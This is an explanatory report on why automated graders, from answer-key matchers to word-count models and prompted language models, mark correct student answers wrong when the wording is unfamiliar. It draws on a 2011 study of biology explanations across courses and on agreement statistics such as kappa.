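# When automated graders mark correct answers wrong because the wording is new to them

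## How automated graders work and what counts as this error

An automated grader is a program that scores written answers. Schools, universities and testing companies use these programs because grading by hand is slow and expensive, while a program can return a score at once. A grader can mark a correct answer wrong because the student expressed a familiar idea in wording that is new to the grader.

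A question in an introductory biology course asked students to explain the evolution of a fish's fins. One student wrote that "a mutant gene for a fish with smaller fins did well" and that a new species followed. Human scorers gave credit because a biologist would plainly read "mutant gene" as a cause of variation, but the automated grader did not. *Applying Computerized-Scoring Models of Written Biological Explanations across Courses and Colleges* (Ha and colleagues, 2011) attributes the failure to the rarity of the phrase. Most students who had the idea wrote "mutation", and others wrote "genetic change" or something similar. "Mutant gene" appeared too rarely in the answers used to build the grader for the program to credit it.

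### What a grader has to go on

The simplest grader checks each answer against an answer key, a stored list or set of rules for accepted answers. *Evaluation of a Computer-Based Morphological Analysis Method for Free-Text Responses* (2024) describes one for an examination in general medicine. The developers listed words that indicate each correct concept, and the program checked whether a response contained them. They left one item out of the study because its correct answer, "the state when he lost consciousness", takes a whole phrase to express, and they could not turn it into a list of words.

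Other graders compare the student's answer with a reference answer supplied by a teacher. The program computes how similar the two texts are and accepts the student's answer if the score passes a threshold, such as the 0.7 that Horbach and Zesch (2019) use as an illustration in *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring*. It can measure similarity by counting shared words or the edits needed to turn one text into the other. It can also draw on outside knowledge of word meanings, from a dictionary-like database such as WordNet or from statistics over a large body of text. The choice of method matters in an example that Horbach and Zesch quote, where the reference answer defines voltage as a "difference" in electrical states and the student wrote "measurement". A program that only counts shared words cannot relate the two.

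Closeness to a model answer also gives little information about an answer that is half right, as Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALICE*, a collection of 16,572 scored answers to German school questions. Their alternative compares the student's answer with a written description of each score level for that question and picks the level that fits best.

An example-based grader learns from many answers that people have already scored. The simplest kind records which words and short word sequences occur in each answer, then learns which of them go with high scores. For the voltage question, "electrical states" would raise an answer's score and "battery" would lower it. The reverse could be true for a question about the power source in an experiment, so this kind of grader generally needs new scored answers for each question. The biology grader that missed "mutant gene" worked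 this way. More recent versions start with a neural network already trained on a large amount of general text and adjust it using the scored answers. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, used answers from 669 high-school students to train twenty such classifiers, one for each of the ten rubric points on each of two biology questions.

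The newest kind of grader is a prompted large language model. The operator gives it the question, the scoring rules and the student's answer, and it returns a score without having been trained on the task. The prompt may also contain a few scored examples. *TeachGrade* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn twenty teacher-scored answers per task into written grading instructions and a searchable store of past decisions.

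These designs overlap. A program that gives a new answer the score of the most similar scored answer both compares and learns from examples. The newest design has not displaced the older ones. Sun and colleagues found that language models prompted without examples generally did worse than trained graders on their German answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse than trained graders, even with ten examples in each prompt, though newer models have since overtaken those two. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) still calls the scoring of short answers "stubbornly hard".

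### Short answers and essays

Most of these designs are for short answers. *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning* (Haller, Aldea and colleagues, 2022) puts the typical length at around 50 words and the limit at about 100. The question limits what a student can reasonably say, and the score depends on content, so spelling and style should not matter. Essay scores also depend on spelling, grammar, coherence and often word choice. An unusual word in a short answer is therefore just another way of expressing the content, whereas in an essay it may be part of what the grader is supposed to assess.

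Automated essay scoring came before automated short-answer grading. Ellis Page argued in 1966 that a computer could score essays, and two years later he described a working program, Project Essay Grade. Short-answer graders first matched concepts against a reference answer, then used classifiers with hand-built features, and later used neural networks and prompted language models.

### When the words change and when the standard changes

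A false negative is a correct answer that a grader marks wrong or scores too low. Graders produce false negatives for many reasons, and a long, tangled sentence can cause one. This report covers false negatives caused by unfamiliar wording, which become more likely when the people writing the answers change their vocabulary.

Let *x* stand for the text of an answer and *y* for the score it deserves. *P*(*x*) describes how often each kind of text turns up, and *P*(*y*|*x*) describes which score is right for a given text. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard distinction between two kinds of change in educational data. In covariate shift, *P*(*x*) changes while *P*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. In concept drift, also called concept shift, *P*(*y*|*x*) changes while *P*(*x*) stays the same.

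Vocabulary shift is a covariate shift in which people use different words for the same ideas while the standard of correctness stays the same. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, define a closely related concept, "vocabulary drift", as a divergence in the frequencies of content words, regardless of their meaning. By their measure, "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" are very different. They chose this definition because language-processing models often react to a change of words even when the meaning barely changes. However, the measure does not take into account the scores that answers deserve, so it rises just as readily when students start writing nonsense in unusual words.

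An invented evolution course illustrates vocabulary shift. In the early weeks, students learn that some animals in a population live and others die, depending on their traits, and they write it that way in their answers. In week five, the lecturer introduces the term "differential survival" for the same idea, and students start using it in their answers. An answer using the term would have deserved full credit in week one too, so only *P*(*x*) has changed.

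In week two, the lecturer in the same course asks what produces variation among offspring, and "mutation" earns full marks. In week six, a lecture covers recombination, the reshuffling of genes when organisms reproduce sexually, and from then on the lecturer expects both causes. "Mutation" on its own is now incomplete and deserves a lower score. This is concept shift, because *P*(*y*|*x*) has changed.

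Vocabulary shift can hurt an example-based grader even though the standard has not changed, because the grader only has an estimate of *P*(*y*|*x*) built from the answers in its training set. Where that set held few or no answers with a certain wording, the estimate is based on little data. "Mutant gene" always deserved credit, but the grader had almost no evidence from which to learn that.

The two changes call for opposite repairs. After the term "differential survival" arrives, the grader should accept something it used to reject. After the lecture on recombination, it should stop giving full marks to something it used to accept. A general drop in performance does not tell an operator which of the two has happened. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) defines the damage from a shift as the grader's average error on the new answers minus its average error on answers like those in training:

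$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{error}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}[\text{error}] > 0$$

Its examples of causes include a changed rubric and changed habits among students. The terminology adds to the confusion because *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of answers and scores, including vocabulary shift. A practical way to tell vocabulary shift from a change in the scoring standard is to have a current teacher regrade some old answers. If the scores match the originals, the standard for those answers has not changed.

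### A new word, a missing idea and a misspelling

A correct answer can differ from the examples a grader was given in more ways than using a new word for an old idea. Horbach and Zesch separate variation in what students say from variation in how they say it, and within the second kind they separate choice of expression from spelling.

"Mutant gene" is a different wording of an idea the rubric already covers, and any biologist applying the rubric will give the credit. Horbach and Zesch consider it impossible, for most questions, to list every correct wording in advance, and Yan and colleagues make the same point about written grading criteria.

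Marking an answer wrong because the rubric lacks a correct idea is a different error from marking it wrong because of unfamiliar wording. One of Horbach and Zesch's examples asks for a US state that borders Mexico, which could be California, Arizona, New Mexico or Texas. If the key omits New Mexico, a student who gives that answer loses the mark even though the wording is ordinary, and a human marker who followed the key exactly would make the same mistake. More training answers will not fix this if the people who scored them relied on the faulty key. Adding New Mexico to the key counts as concept shift if *y* is the score that the rubric assigns, because the standard changes. It does not count if *y* is the score that the facts warrant, because the correction only fixes an error in the key. The second definition suits the study of false negatives better, because under the first the student's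 answer was not correct until somebody corrected the key.

When a word is misspelled, only the string of letters is new, not the word or the idea. In the biology study by Ha and colleagues, human scorers read "preditor" as "predator", but the software could not. A spell-checker can fix many such cases, but it doesn't help with "mutant gene", which is spelled correctly. Misspellings also affect some grader designs less than others. In *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, Horbach, Ding and Zesch found that graders which use sequences of characters as well as whole words were robust to misspellings at the rate found in a large set of American school answers.

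### What agreement figures measure

Researchers usually judge a grader by how well its scores agree with a person's. The percentage of identical scores is the obvious figure, but it flatters. If a teacher and a program each pass 60% of answers entirely at random, they will still agree on 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Kappa, introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1960, removes the part that chance would produce:

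$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader awards each score. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Ha and colleagues follow the common convention of calling values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and those above 0.80 "near perfect", but acknowledge that the bands are subjective.

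Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense on a graded scale, where a 2 in place of a 3 is a smaller mistake than a 0. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) gives each disagreement a weight equal to the square of its size:

$$D_o = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,O_{ij}, \qquad D_e = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,E_{ij}, \qquad \text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*O*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of answers to which one grader gave score *i* and the other gave score *j*, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected by chance. *D*<sub>o</sub> is therefore the total weighted disagreement between the graders, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the total that chance would produce. On a scale from 0 to 3, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. With only two possible scores, QWK equals kappa. According to Horbach and Zesch, QWK became the usual measure through its use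 in the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public competition in automated scoring.

Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how closely human graders agree with each other. *ARGUE-TIRA* (2026) reports that QWK between human scorers on the ASAP essays ran from about 0.61 to 0.85, depending on the essay question. Sun and colleagues report human agreement between 0.65 and 0.86 for the concepts and skills in the German school answers. A program that scores 0.75 may therefore be as good as a second teacher on one task and clearly worse on another.

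Even a score above every human benchmark can hide the failure on "mutant gene". Suppose a test has 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct. The grader's only mistakes are marking 20 correct answers wrong, all of them in new wording.

| | Grader: correct | Grader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: correct | 580 | 20 | 600 |
| Teacher: wrong | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

Observed agreement is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.516. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516), or about 0.96, well within the "near perfect" band. But the grader gets all 20 answers in the new wording wrong.

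A second grader might also mark 20 correct answers wrong, but at random among the 600. Its table would be identical to the first grader's, and so would every statistic computed from it. But if a student gives a correct answer in the new wording, the second grader has only about a 3% chance of marking it wrong, while the first is certain to.

Good totals also hide concentrated errors in real graders. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues took 304 answers that experts had scored on ten rubric points each and measured agreement by answer quality. The automated graders agreed well with the experts on answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong, but much less on those in between, while a second human expert's agreement stayed steady. On answers that met four to six of the ten points, GPT-4o with two examples in its prompt misjudged an average of three or more of them. Yan and colleagues report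 errors that cancelled out within a single mathematics solution. Their program's preliminary pass gave one step a point too many and another a point too few, so its total matched the teacher's 4 out of 12.

Kappa does eventually fall if the new wording becomes common. If 200 of the 600 correct answers use it and the grader still rejects them all, agreement falls to 80% and kappa to about 0.62. The grader has not changed, and it treats the new wording no worse than it did when kappa was 0.96. Overall agreement depends on both how badly a grader treats a kind of answer and how common that kind is, so it cannot show this error. To see it, someone has to pick out the answers in new wording and count the mistakes on those alone.

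## How an unknown word lowers a score

An unfamiliar word can lower a student's score in different ways, depending on how the grader turns text into a number. In an invented example, a question asks where new inherited traits come from, and the teacher's reference answer is "Mutation changes DNA". One student writes "A mutant gene alters the DNA". The phrasing is loose, because a mutant gene is already altered DNA, but the idea is right and most biology teachers would give the mark.

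### An answer key with no matching entry

Suppose the answer key accepts any answer that contains "mutation" or "genetic change". The program searches the student's sentence for those two strings, finds neither and gives zero. It doesn't use the rest of the sentence, so the student gets the same score as someone who left the page blank.

Matching of this kind works well when a question has a short list of right answers. *Improving Automated Assessment for Student Open-responses in Mathematics* (Baral, 2022) describes its accuracy on such questions as near-perfect. For more open-ended questions, developers have tried to make more answers match. C-rater, a program from the American organisation Educational Testing Service, converts sentences with different structures to a common form before it looks for the required concepts. According to *Automatic Short Answer Grading and Feedback Using Text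 Mining Methods* (Süzen, Gorban and colleagues, 2018), it also allows for differences in pronouns, word forms, synonyms and spelling, and it reached 84% agreement with human graders on reading-comprehension answers. But without a list or rule that relates "mutant gene" to "mutation", the converted sentence still fails to match.

### A word-count model with no weight for the word

A word-count model collects a vocabulary from its training answers, then represents each new answer as a row of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary. A word outside that vocabulary has no place in the row. *Feature extraction*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, demonstrates this with a nine-word vocabulary taken from four short sentences. The text "Something completely new." becomes a row of nine zeros, as an empty text would.

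A word can also be missing from the vocabulary even though students used it in the training answers, because developers often remove rare words. Before sorting the answers of 29 computing students into groups, Süzen and colleagues dropped every word that appeared in fewer than 10% of the answers, so they kept only words that at least three students had used. Together with other cleaning, this cut 163 words to 20. Removing rare words is sensible on average, since one or two answers give little evidence about which score goes with a word, but it also removes phrases like "mutant gene".

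Collecting more answers helps only up to a point. *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (2025) connects the problem to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few words account for much of a text and most words are rare. Answers follow a similar pattern, with a few wordings very common and most rare or unique. A larger training set includes some of the rare wordings, but the next class will write others.

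Once the program has its row of counts, it multiplies each count by a weight learned from the scored answers and adds up the results. Take an invented model with a starting value of −2.0 and weights for three words:

$$z = -2.0 + 3.0\,x_{\text{mutation}} + 0.9\,x_{\text{DNA}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{gene}}, \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each *x* is 1 if the word occurs in the answer and 0 if it does not. The second formula turns the total into a probability. The answer "mutation in the DNA" has a total of 1.9, which gives a probability of 0.87. "Mutant gene" has a total of −1.6, which gives 0.17. The student's full sentence also contains "DNA", which raises the probability to 0.33, below the 0.5 needed to pass.

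The answer fails because the model's starting value is negative, not because "mutant" counts against it. A text with none of the three words has a probability of only 0.12, and only words with positive weights can raise it. On an easy question, where nearly all the training answers were right, the starting value could be positive. An answer in unfamiliar wording would then pass by default, whether it was right or wrong.

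One simple way to connect related words is stemming, which cuts off word endings. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "mutation" and "mutate" to "mutat" but leaves "mutant" unchanged, so it would not help this student. Another way is to count short sequences of letters as well as whole words. Two of the four three-letter sequences in "mutant" also occur in "mutation", so the answer would get some of the credit attached to the familiar word. This method would not connect "alters" with "changes", because they share no three-letter sequence.

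### How far scoring rested on word choice

In the short-answer round of the 2012 ASAP competition, 256 teams built programs to score answers to ten questions. Four of the five prize-winning systems relied mainly on which words, word sequences or character sequences an answer contained. The winner, Luis Tandalla, also wrote search patterns by hand for the key concepts in each question, which took a great deal of work. His final kappa was 0.747, against 0.739 for the runner-up.

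Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, used the same questions to test whether information about grammar would improve the scores. They built one scoring system and varied only its features. The figures are quadratic weighted kappas, averaged across the ten questions using the competition's method.

| Features | QWK |
|---|---|
| Words, word stems and character sequences | 0.753 |
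| The same, plus topics, length and counts of grammatical errors | 0.759 |
| The same, plus grammatical dependencies | 0.767 |
| All features | 0.768 |

A grammatical dependency is a pair of words with the relation between them, such as "gene" as the subject of "alters". Dependencies let a grader distinguish "foxes eat rabbits" from "rabbits eat foxes", which contain the same words. Adding them brought a gain of 0.008, the largest of any single addition, which mattered in a contest where 0.011 separated first place from tenth on the public leaderboard. Still, word choice alone produced about 98% of the best system's kappa. The system did best on two biology questions that asked students to list specific concepts or processes. It fell further behind human scorers on two reading questions that asked for a conclusion with supporting examples.

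The grammar features probably did very little to help a student with unusual wording. The system used the 1,000 most frequent dependencies for each question, and a dependency that contains a rare word is at least as rare as the word. Some versions also recorded half a dependency, such as "alters" with any subject, which could match an answer whose subject was new, but only if "alters" was itself common enough.

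### A similarity grader that finds too little in common

A similarity grader needs no weights for individual words. If each answer is a set of words, a common measure of similarity is the cosine, which divides the number of shared words by the square root of the product of the two set sizes:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

After the program drops "a" and "the", the reference answer is {mutation, changes, DNA} and the student's answer is {mutant, gene, alters, DNA}. They share only "DNA", so the cosine is 1/√12, or 0.29, and the answer fails at a threshold of 0.7. If the program has a list that maps "mutant" to "mutation" and "alters" to "changes", the two answers share three words and the cosine rises to 0.87.

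An unmatched word lowers the score here, whereas it has no effect in the word-count model. Each unmatched word makes the student's set larger and the cosine smaller. Without "gene", the original answer would have scored 0.33 instead of 0.29. A student who adds a correct explanation therefore loses a little with every word that the reference answer lacks.

A general dictionary is not always enough to build the synonym list. *Joint Multi-Domain Learning for Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Saha, Foltz and colleagues, 2019) gives the reference answer "If the motor runs, the object is a conductor". In a question about circuits, "works" means the same as "runs", but the two verbs are not synonyms in general. Other equivalences hold in every subject, such as the one between "when the string is tighter, the pitch is higher" and "the pitch is higher if the string is tighter". Saha and colleagues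 therefore trained one scorer on answers from all subjects and another for each subject, then added the two scores. On a large commercial dataset and a public benchmark, the combination did better than either part alone.

Word embeddings reduce the problem without a hand-made list of synonyms. An embedding represents a word as a row of numbers, based on the words that appear around it in a large collection of text. "Alters" and "changes" appear in similar contexts, so their numbers are similar, and the grader can treat them as a near match instead of a complete mismatch. Embeddings help less with technical terms. Terms that are rare in general text get unreliable embeddings, and terms that also have an everyday meaning get embeddings that reflect that meaning, so "conductor" may be treated as similar to "orchestra". Some systems give the same default embedding to every word they don't recognize,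 and so treat all those words as identical.

In a master's thesis at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Baral examined where a grader of this type went wrong. The grader used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a whole sentence into a row of 768 numbers. For each new answer to a mathematics question, it found the past answer to the same question with the most similar numbers and copied its score, from 0 to 4. Twelve middle-school teachers tried the grader in a pilot, which produced 30,371 scored answers. Baral then tested which features of an answer were associated with larger errors.

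The program's scoring error was largest for answers with pictures, which it could not process, and next largest for answers with mathematical terms. An answer made up entirely of numbers, symbols and expressions had a predicted error 0.44 points larger than an answer with none. The difference shrank to 0.08 when Baral accounted for the student, problem and teacher. So most of the extra error seems to come from the problems or students that tend to produce such answers, rather than from the terms themselves. The analysis also did not distinguish scores that were too high from scores that were too low, so it does not give a rate of false negatives.

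Baral suggests that the model may give numbers it doesn't recognise the same default embedding, which could make "the answer is 4.3333" and "the answer is 2.987" look the same. That explanation fits older word embeddings better than Sentence-BERT, which splits an unfamiliar number into smaller pieces. More likely, the two sentences' embeddings were too similar for the grader to tell apart because only the number differed.

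The fix was a simple second program that, for each problem, picked out five of the most frequent mathematical terms in past answers and learned which scores went with them. Another model combined its predictions with those of the sentence grader. On a separate set of about 141,600 answers, kappa rose from 0.476 to 0.508, and the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error that gives large mistakes extra weight, fell from 0.577 to 0.524. A baseline that used only the identity of the student and the problem had a kappa of 0.370. Because the improvement comes from something close to an answer key learned from data, it doesn't help a student who writes a correct expression that few others have used.

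### Models that split words into pieces

Modern language models avoid missing entries by building words from a fixed stock of pieces. A common word is usually a single piece, while a rarer one is split into several, so "mutant" might become "mut" and "ant". The stock includes single characters or bytes, so the model can represent practically any word. A word can still be unfamiliar if the model has little evidence about what that combination of pieces means or which score goes with it.

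Suppose the training set has 400 answers that contain "mutation", nearly all of them correct, and three that contain "mutant gene", two of which lost the mark for some other reason. Unlike the word-count model, a language model already links the two expressions before it is trained on these answers. But three examples are weak evidence that "mutant gene" is acceptable, and the two that lost the mark are misleading. The grader may assign lower confidence to the student's answer, or it may learn to associate the phrase with failure.

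How a model splits words into pieces may also affect the scores it gives. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored the ASAP short answers. Agreement with human scorers improved with the size of the model's vocabulary of word pieces up to a point, then tapered off. The proposed explanation is that a model with a small vocabulary breaks children's unusual spellings into too many fragments, while a very large vocabulary includes pieces that rarely appeared in the model's training data. The evidence for this is indirect because models with different vocabularies also differ in other ways, and the paper advises readers to trust only the direction of its estimates, not their size.

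More direct evidence comes from Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. They had 17 language models grade two public collections of science answers and estimated how hard each answer was to grade:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ grades answer } j \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j + u_{i,t(j)})$$

Here σ is the function that turned totals into probabilities in the word-count model. The model's overall ability is *θ*<sub>i</sub>, the difficulty of the answer is *b*<sub>j</sub>, and *u* allows for a model that does unusually well or badly on one question. An answer counts as difficult if many models give it the wrong label, whether or not the student was right.

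Answers that shared fewer words with the reference answer were harder to grade, with correlations of −0.20 in one collection and −0.16 in the other. Answers unlike those of other students were also harder, with correlations of about 0.21 in both. These correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in difficulty. Cong and colleagues add that they have not shown a cause. An answer with few words in common with the reference may be hard to grade because it is vague or half right, not because its wording is new. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models now available.

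As answers became harder, the models more often labelled correct ones "partially correct". In *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy*, too, most errors involved the "Incomplete" label, and few confused correct answers with incorrect ones. The student with the mutant gene might therefore lose only part of the mark when graded by a language model, but would have lost all of it when graded against an answer key.

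Replacing words with synonyms is one way to test for this error, but the results need checking by hand because the replacement can change an answer's meaning. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used software to alter student answers, then had them graded by Qwen 2.5, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Synonym replacement harmed its grading more than any other alteration they tried. They examined two answers that the model had accepted before the change and rejected after it. In one, the software had turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", which is wrong. In the other, it had garbled a clear comparison of minerals, and the model's explanation for rejecting it referred to quartz, which the answer did not mention. Neither case shows the model rejecting a correct synonym. Paraphrasing the answers made almost no difference or helped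 slightly, which suggests that this model graded new wording well as long as the meaning stayed the same.

### Familiar words in a wrong answer

A grader that rewards familiar words also rewards them in wrong answers. "Mutation never changes DNA" contradicts the reference answer, but the word-count model has no weight for "never" and gives it a probability of 0.87, the same as for "mutation in the DNA". A similarity grader does no better with it:

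| Answer | Correct? | Cosine | Cosine with synonyms mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mutant gene alters the DNA | Yes | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Animals alter their DNA | No | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mutation never changes DNA | No | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.25 would accept the first answer, which is correct, but it would also accept both wrong answers. No threshold on the plain cosine can accept only the correct answer, because both wrong ones score higher. Mapping the synonyms works better, since it raises the correct answer's score well above the old threshold. But it also doubles the score of "Animals alter their DNA", which would then pass at a threshold of 0.65, and it cannot separate the correct answer from the answer that denies it. Embeddings carry a similar risk because opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" appear in similar contexts, so a grader may treat them as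 near matches.

Higgins and colleagues warn that if relevant vocabulary is enough for a high score, students will practise producing it instead of learning the subject. They see this as a reason to include grammar in a grader even where it hardly improves agreement with human scorers.

Language models make the same kind of error when they interpret an answer too generously. Deng and colleagues found that their model was more lenient overall than the human graders and often gave partial credit to irrelevant answers. In Cong and colleagues' data, the models often labelled difficult answers correct when the answers were only partly correct. A model that readily fills in what a student probably meant will give more credit to unusual wording, but also to answers that leave out part of the idea.

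*Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* reports this trade-off in a mid-term exam worth 10% of the final grade in a large introductory college course. Azad, Chen and colleagues used an imperfect program that graded short answers while students were still taking the exam and showed them correct solutions to compare with their own. They found that allowing several attempts could eliminate the false negatives that occurred on the first attempt, but also led to more false positives. A student whose correct answer had been rejected could reword it, but a student with a wrong answer also got another chance to find wording that the grader would accept.

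## The same questions put to students on other courses

The "mutant gene" answer comes from *Applying Computerized-Scoring Models of Written Biological Explanations across Courses and Colleges*, the closest study of unfamiliar wording as a cause of grading errors. Ha, Nehm, Urban-Lurain and Merrill built graders from the answers of one group of students, tested them on answers from other groups, and then read the answers that the graders had scored incorrectly.

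### Three groups and one standard

The students were taking introductory biology at two large American universities. The Ohio State group was not majoring in biology. Michigan State had two groups, one of non-majors and one of biology majors. All three groups answered the same four questions, which asked how biologists would explain the evolution of a shrew's incisors, a snail's foot, a fish's fins and a fly's wings. The answers averaged a little over 40 words.

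Two biologists read every answer and recorded which of five concepts it contained: variation and its causes, heredity, competition, limited resources, and differential survival, which here included differences in reproduction. They gave credit only for accurate statements. Both had used the scoring rubric for more than two years, and their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.988 to 1.000. In earlier studies, scorers with limited training had averaged 0.86.

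The same two people applied the same rubric to all three groups, so the standard of correctness stayed fixed, and concept shift could not explain why a grader did badly on a new group. The cause had to be something about that group's answers, such as their wording or how often they contained a given idea.

The grader was a free program called SIDE, which built word-count models of the kind described earlier. Ha and colleagues took 500 answers from each of the three groups. For each concept, they trained a model on one group's answers and tested it on the other two groups. That made six pairings of training and test group, or 30 tests across the five concepts. A further experiment used 1,056 answers from Ohio State. The paper's total of 2,556 answers is the sum of these sets, but the 500 Ohio State answers seem to be part of the 1,056, so the number of different answers was probably nearer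 2,056.

### The concept mattered more than the training group

Kappa was above 0.80, the "near perfect" band, in 18 of the 30 tests, and raw agreement was above 90% in 24. The paper's account of the separate concepts adds up to 20 tests above 0.80, and the paper does not explain the difference. The results depended much more on the concept than on which group had supplied the training answers.

| Concept | How students expressed it | Kappa on other groups |
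|---|---|---|
| Heredity | In consistent wording | Above 0.80 in every test |
| Limited resources | In consistent wording | Above 0.80 in every test |
| Variation | In several ways, most often "mutation" | Above 0.80 in every test |
| Competition | With a few forms of "compete", but in only 1–2% of answers | Mostly below 0.80 |
| Differential survival | In many different ways | Mostly below 0.80 |

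The models for competition and differential survival reached 0.80 in only two of their twelve tests. A heredity model trained in Ohio worked in Michigan, and vice versa, but a differential survival model performed poorly in most pairings.

*Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024), which deals with an international reading assessment, explains that a model learns more easily to score a question if the question leaves students little freedom in their wording. Heredity fits this pattern, but competition doesn't. Students had very few ways to express competition, but only about 10 answers in 500 mentioned it, so the program had too few examples to learn from.

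A few errors can also lower kappa sharply when a concept is rare. If 10 answers in 500 mention competition and a grader misses four of them but makes no other mistake, it agrees with the human scorers on 99.2% of the answers, but its kappa is about 0.75. The low figures for competition are therefore weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar wording.

Differential survival is the better evidence. Most students in every group used the idea, so the program had plenty of examples, but the students expressed it in too many ways. Some wrote "survived better" or "increase their survival", and others wrote "the species dies while others survive".

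The automated graders' errors on differential survival included false positives as well as false negatives. Ha and colleagues compared how often the graders and the human scorers found each concept across a whole group, and the totals were close, with a slight difference for differential survival in the Ohio State group. A grader with a kappa of 0.60 makes many mistakes on individual answers, so its totals could be nearly right only if its false negatives and false positives roughly cancelled out.

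### The misjudged answers

"Mutant gene" failed because it was rare, but other correct answers failed because of their sentence structure. One student wrote that fish with large fins were "not suitable for the living environment" in their area, "so the fish with smaller fins survive and reproduce". This correctly describes differential survival and contains the words "survive and reproduce". But the student contrasted the two kinds of fish instead of using a phrase such as "survived better", and few other students had phrased the comparison that way.

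Another student lost credit for a long answer about how mutation "creates new sequences of DNA" that code for a new or different protein. The human scorers followed the argument despite several grammatical mistakes, but the automated grader failed to detect it. Ha and colleagues classed both answers as complex expressions and suggested adding such cases to the models by hand.

Misspellings also caused errors. Besides "preditor", the students wrote "servive" for "survive" and "springoffs" for "offspring", and one ran two words together as "foodso". Such mistakes affect overall scores less than these examples might suggest, because misspelled words are uncommon in explanations of this kind and a student who misspells one key word has often expressed the same idea elsewhere in the answer. When misspellings change a result, they tend to produce more false positives than false negatives.

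The false positives in the 2011 study had a different cause. A student explaining why a fly lost its wings wrote that the fly had to evolve in order "to survive", and in the next sentence that its wings were "no longer needed". The grader combined "survive" and "longer" and gave credit for differential survival, as if the student had written "survive longer". Another answer, about the shrew, mentioned an "allele mutation" and several kinds of selection. The grader credited it because it had many of the right terms, even though it lacked an essential part of the explanation.

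Ha and colleagues give examples of each kind of error but no counts, so readers cannot tell how many of the false negatives came from unfamiliar wording and how many from spelling or long sentences.

### The word "differential" and the size of the training set

The models for differential survival did worse in pairings that involved the Michigan State non-majors. Kappa was about 0.60 in those pairings, even when the other group was biology majors at the same university, compared with nearly 0.80 between the Ohio State non-majors and the Michigan State majors.

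The researchers found a difference in vocabulary that might help explain this. The word "differential", in phrases such as "differential survival success", occurred 12 times in the 500 answers from the Michigan State non-majors, three times in the Ohio State answers and once in the Michigan State majors' answers. The program therefore used "differential" as a sign of the concept when it was trained on the non-majors' answers, but not when it was trained on either of the other sets.

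This one word cannot account for much of the gap. If about 60% of answers contain the concept and the grader credits it about as often as the human scorers do, a kappa of 0.80 means roughly 48 disagreements in 500 answers, and a kappa of 0.60 means roughly 96. Twelve uses of "differential" could explain at most 12 of the 48 extra disagreements. Ha and colleagues give the word as an example of a broader difference in language, but they do not measure the rest of it.

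They also tested whether more training answers would help. Raising the number of Ohio State answers from 500 to 1,056 increased the word list in the variation model from 268 entries to 386, because terms that had been too rare to include now occurred often enough. Besides "mutation", students wrote "different alleles" and "error in DNA", and a larger sample contains more of these phrases. For heredity, where the wording was already consistent, the larger sample raised kappa by only 0.04 to 0.05. The gain for variation was larger, though the paper prints it as "0.14 to 0.80", which must be a misprint because the models had started above 0.80.

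Across all five concepts, the larger sample improved kappa in nine of ten tests on the Michigan State groups, usually by a small amount. In many cases, though, raw agreement was slightly higher with the smaller sample. With the larger sample, kappa for differential survival was 0.89 in one Michigan State group but only 0.69 in the other. All the extra answers came from Ohio State, so they could include wordings that were rare there but were less likely to include wordings that only the Michigan students used.

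### Whether students copy their instructor

Ha and colleagues suggest that students may imitate their instructor's language. If one lecturer says "differential survival" and another uses everyday words, their students will write different answers even if they have learned the same thing, and a grader trained on one class will not recognize some of the wording used in the other. If so, assigning a new instructor to a course could be enough to change the vocabulary of its students' answers.

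The results are compatible with this idea. The Michigan State non-majors differed from both the majors on their own campus and the non-majors in Ohio, so neither the university nor the choice of major explains the difference by itself, but something about that particular course might.

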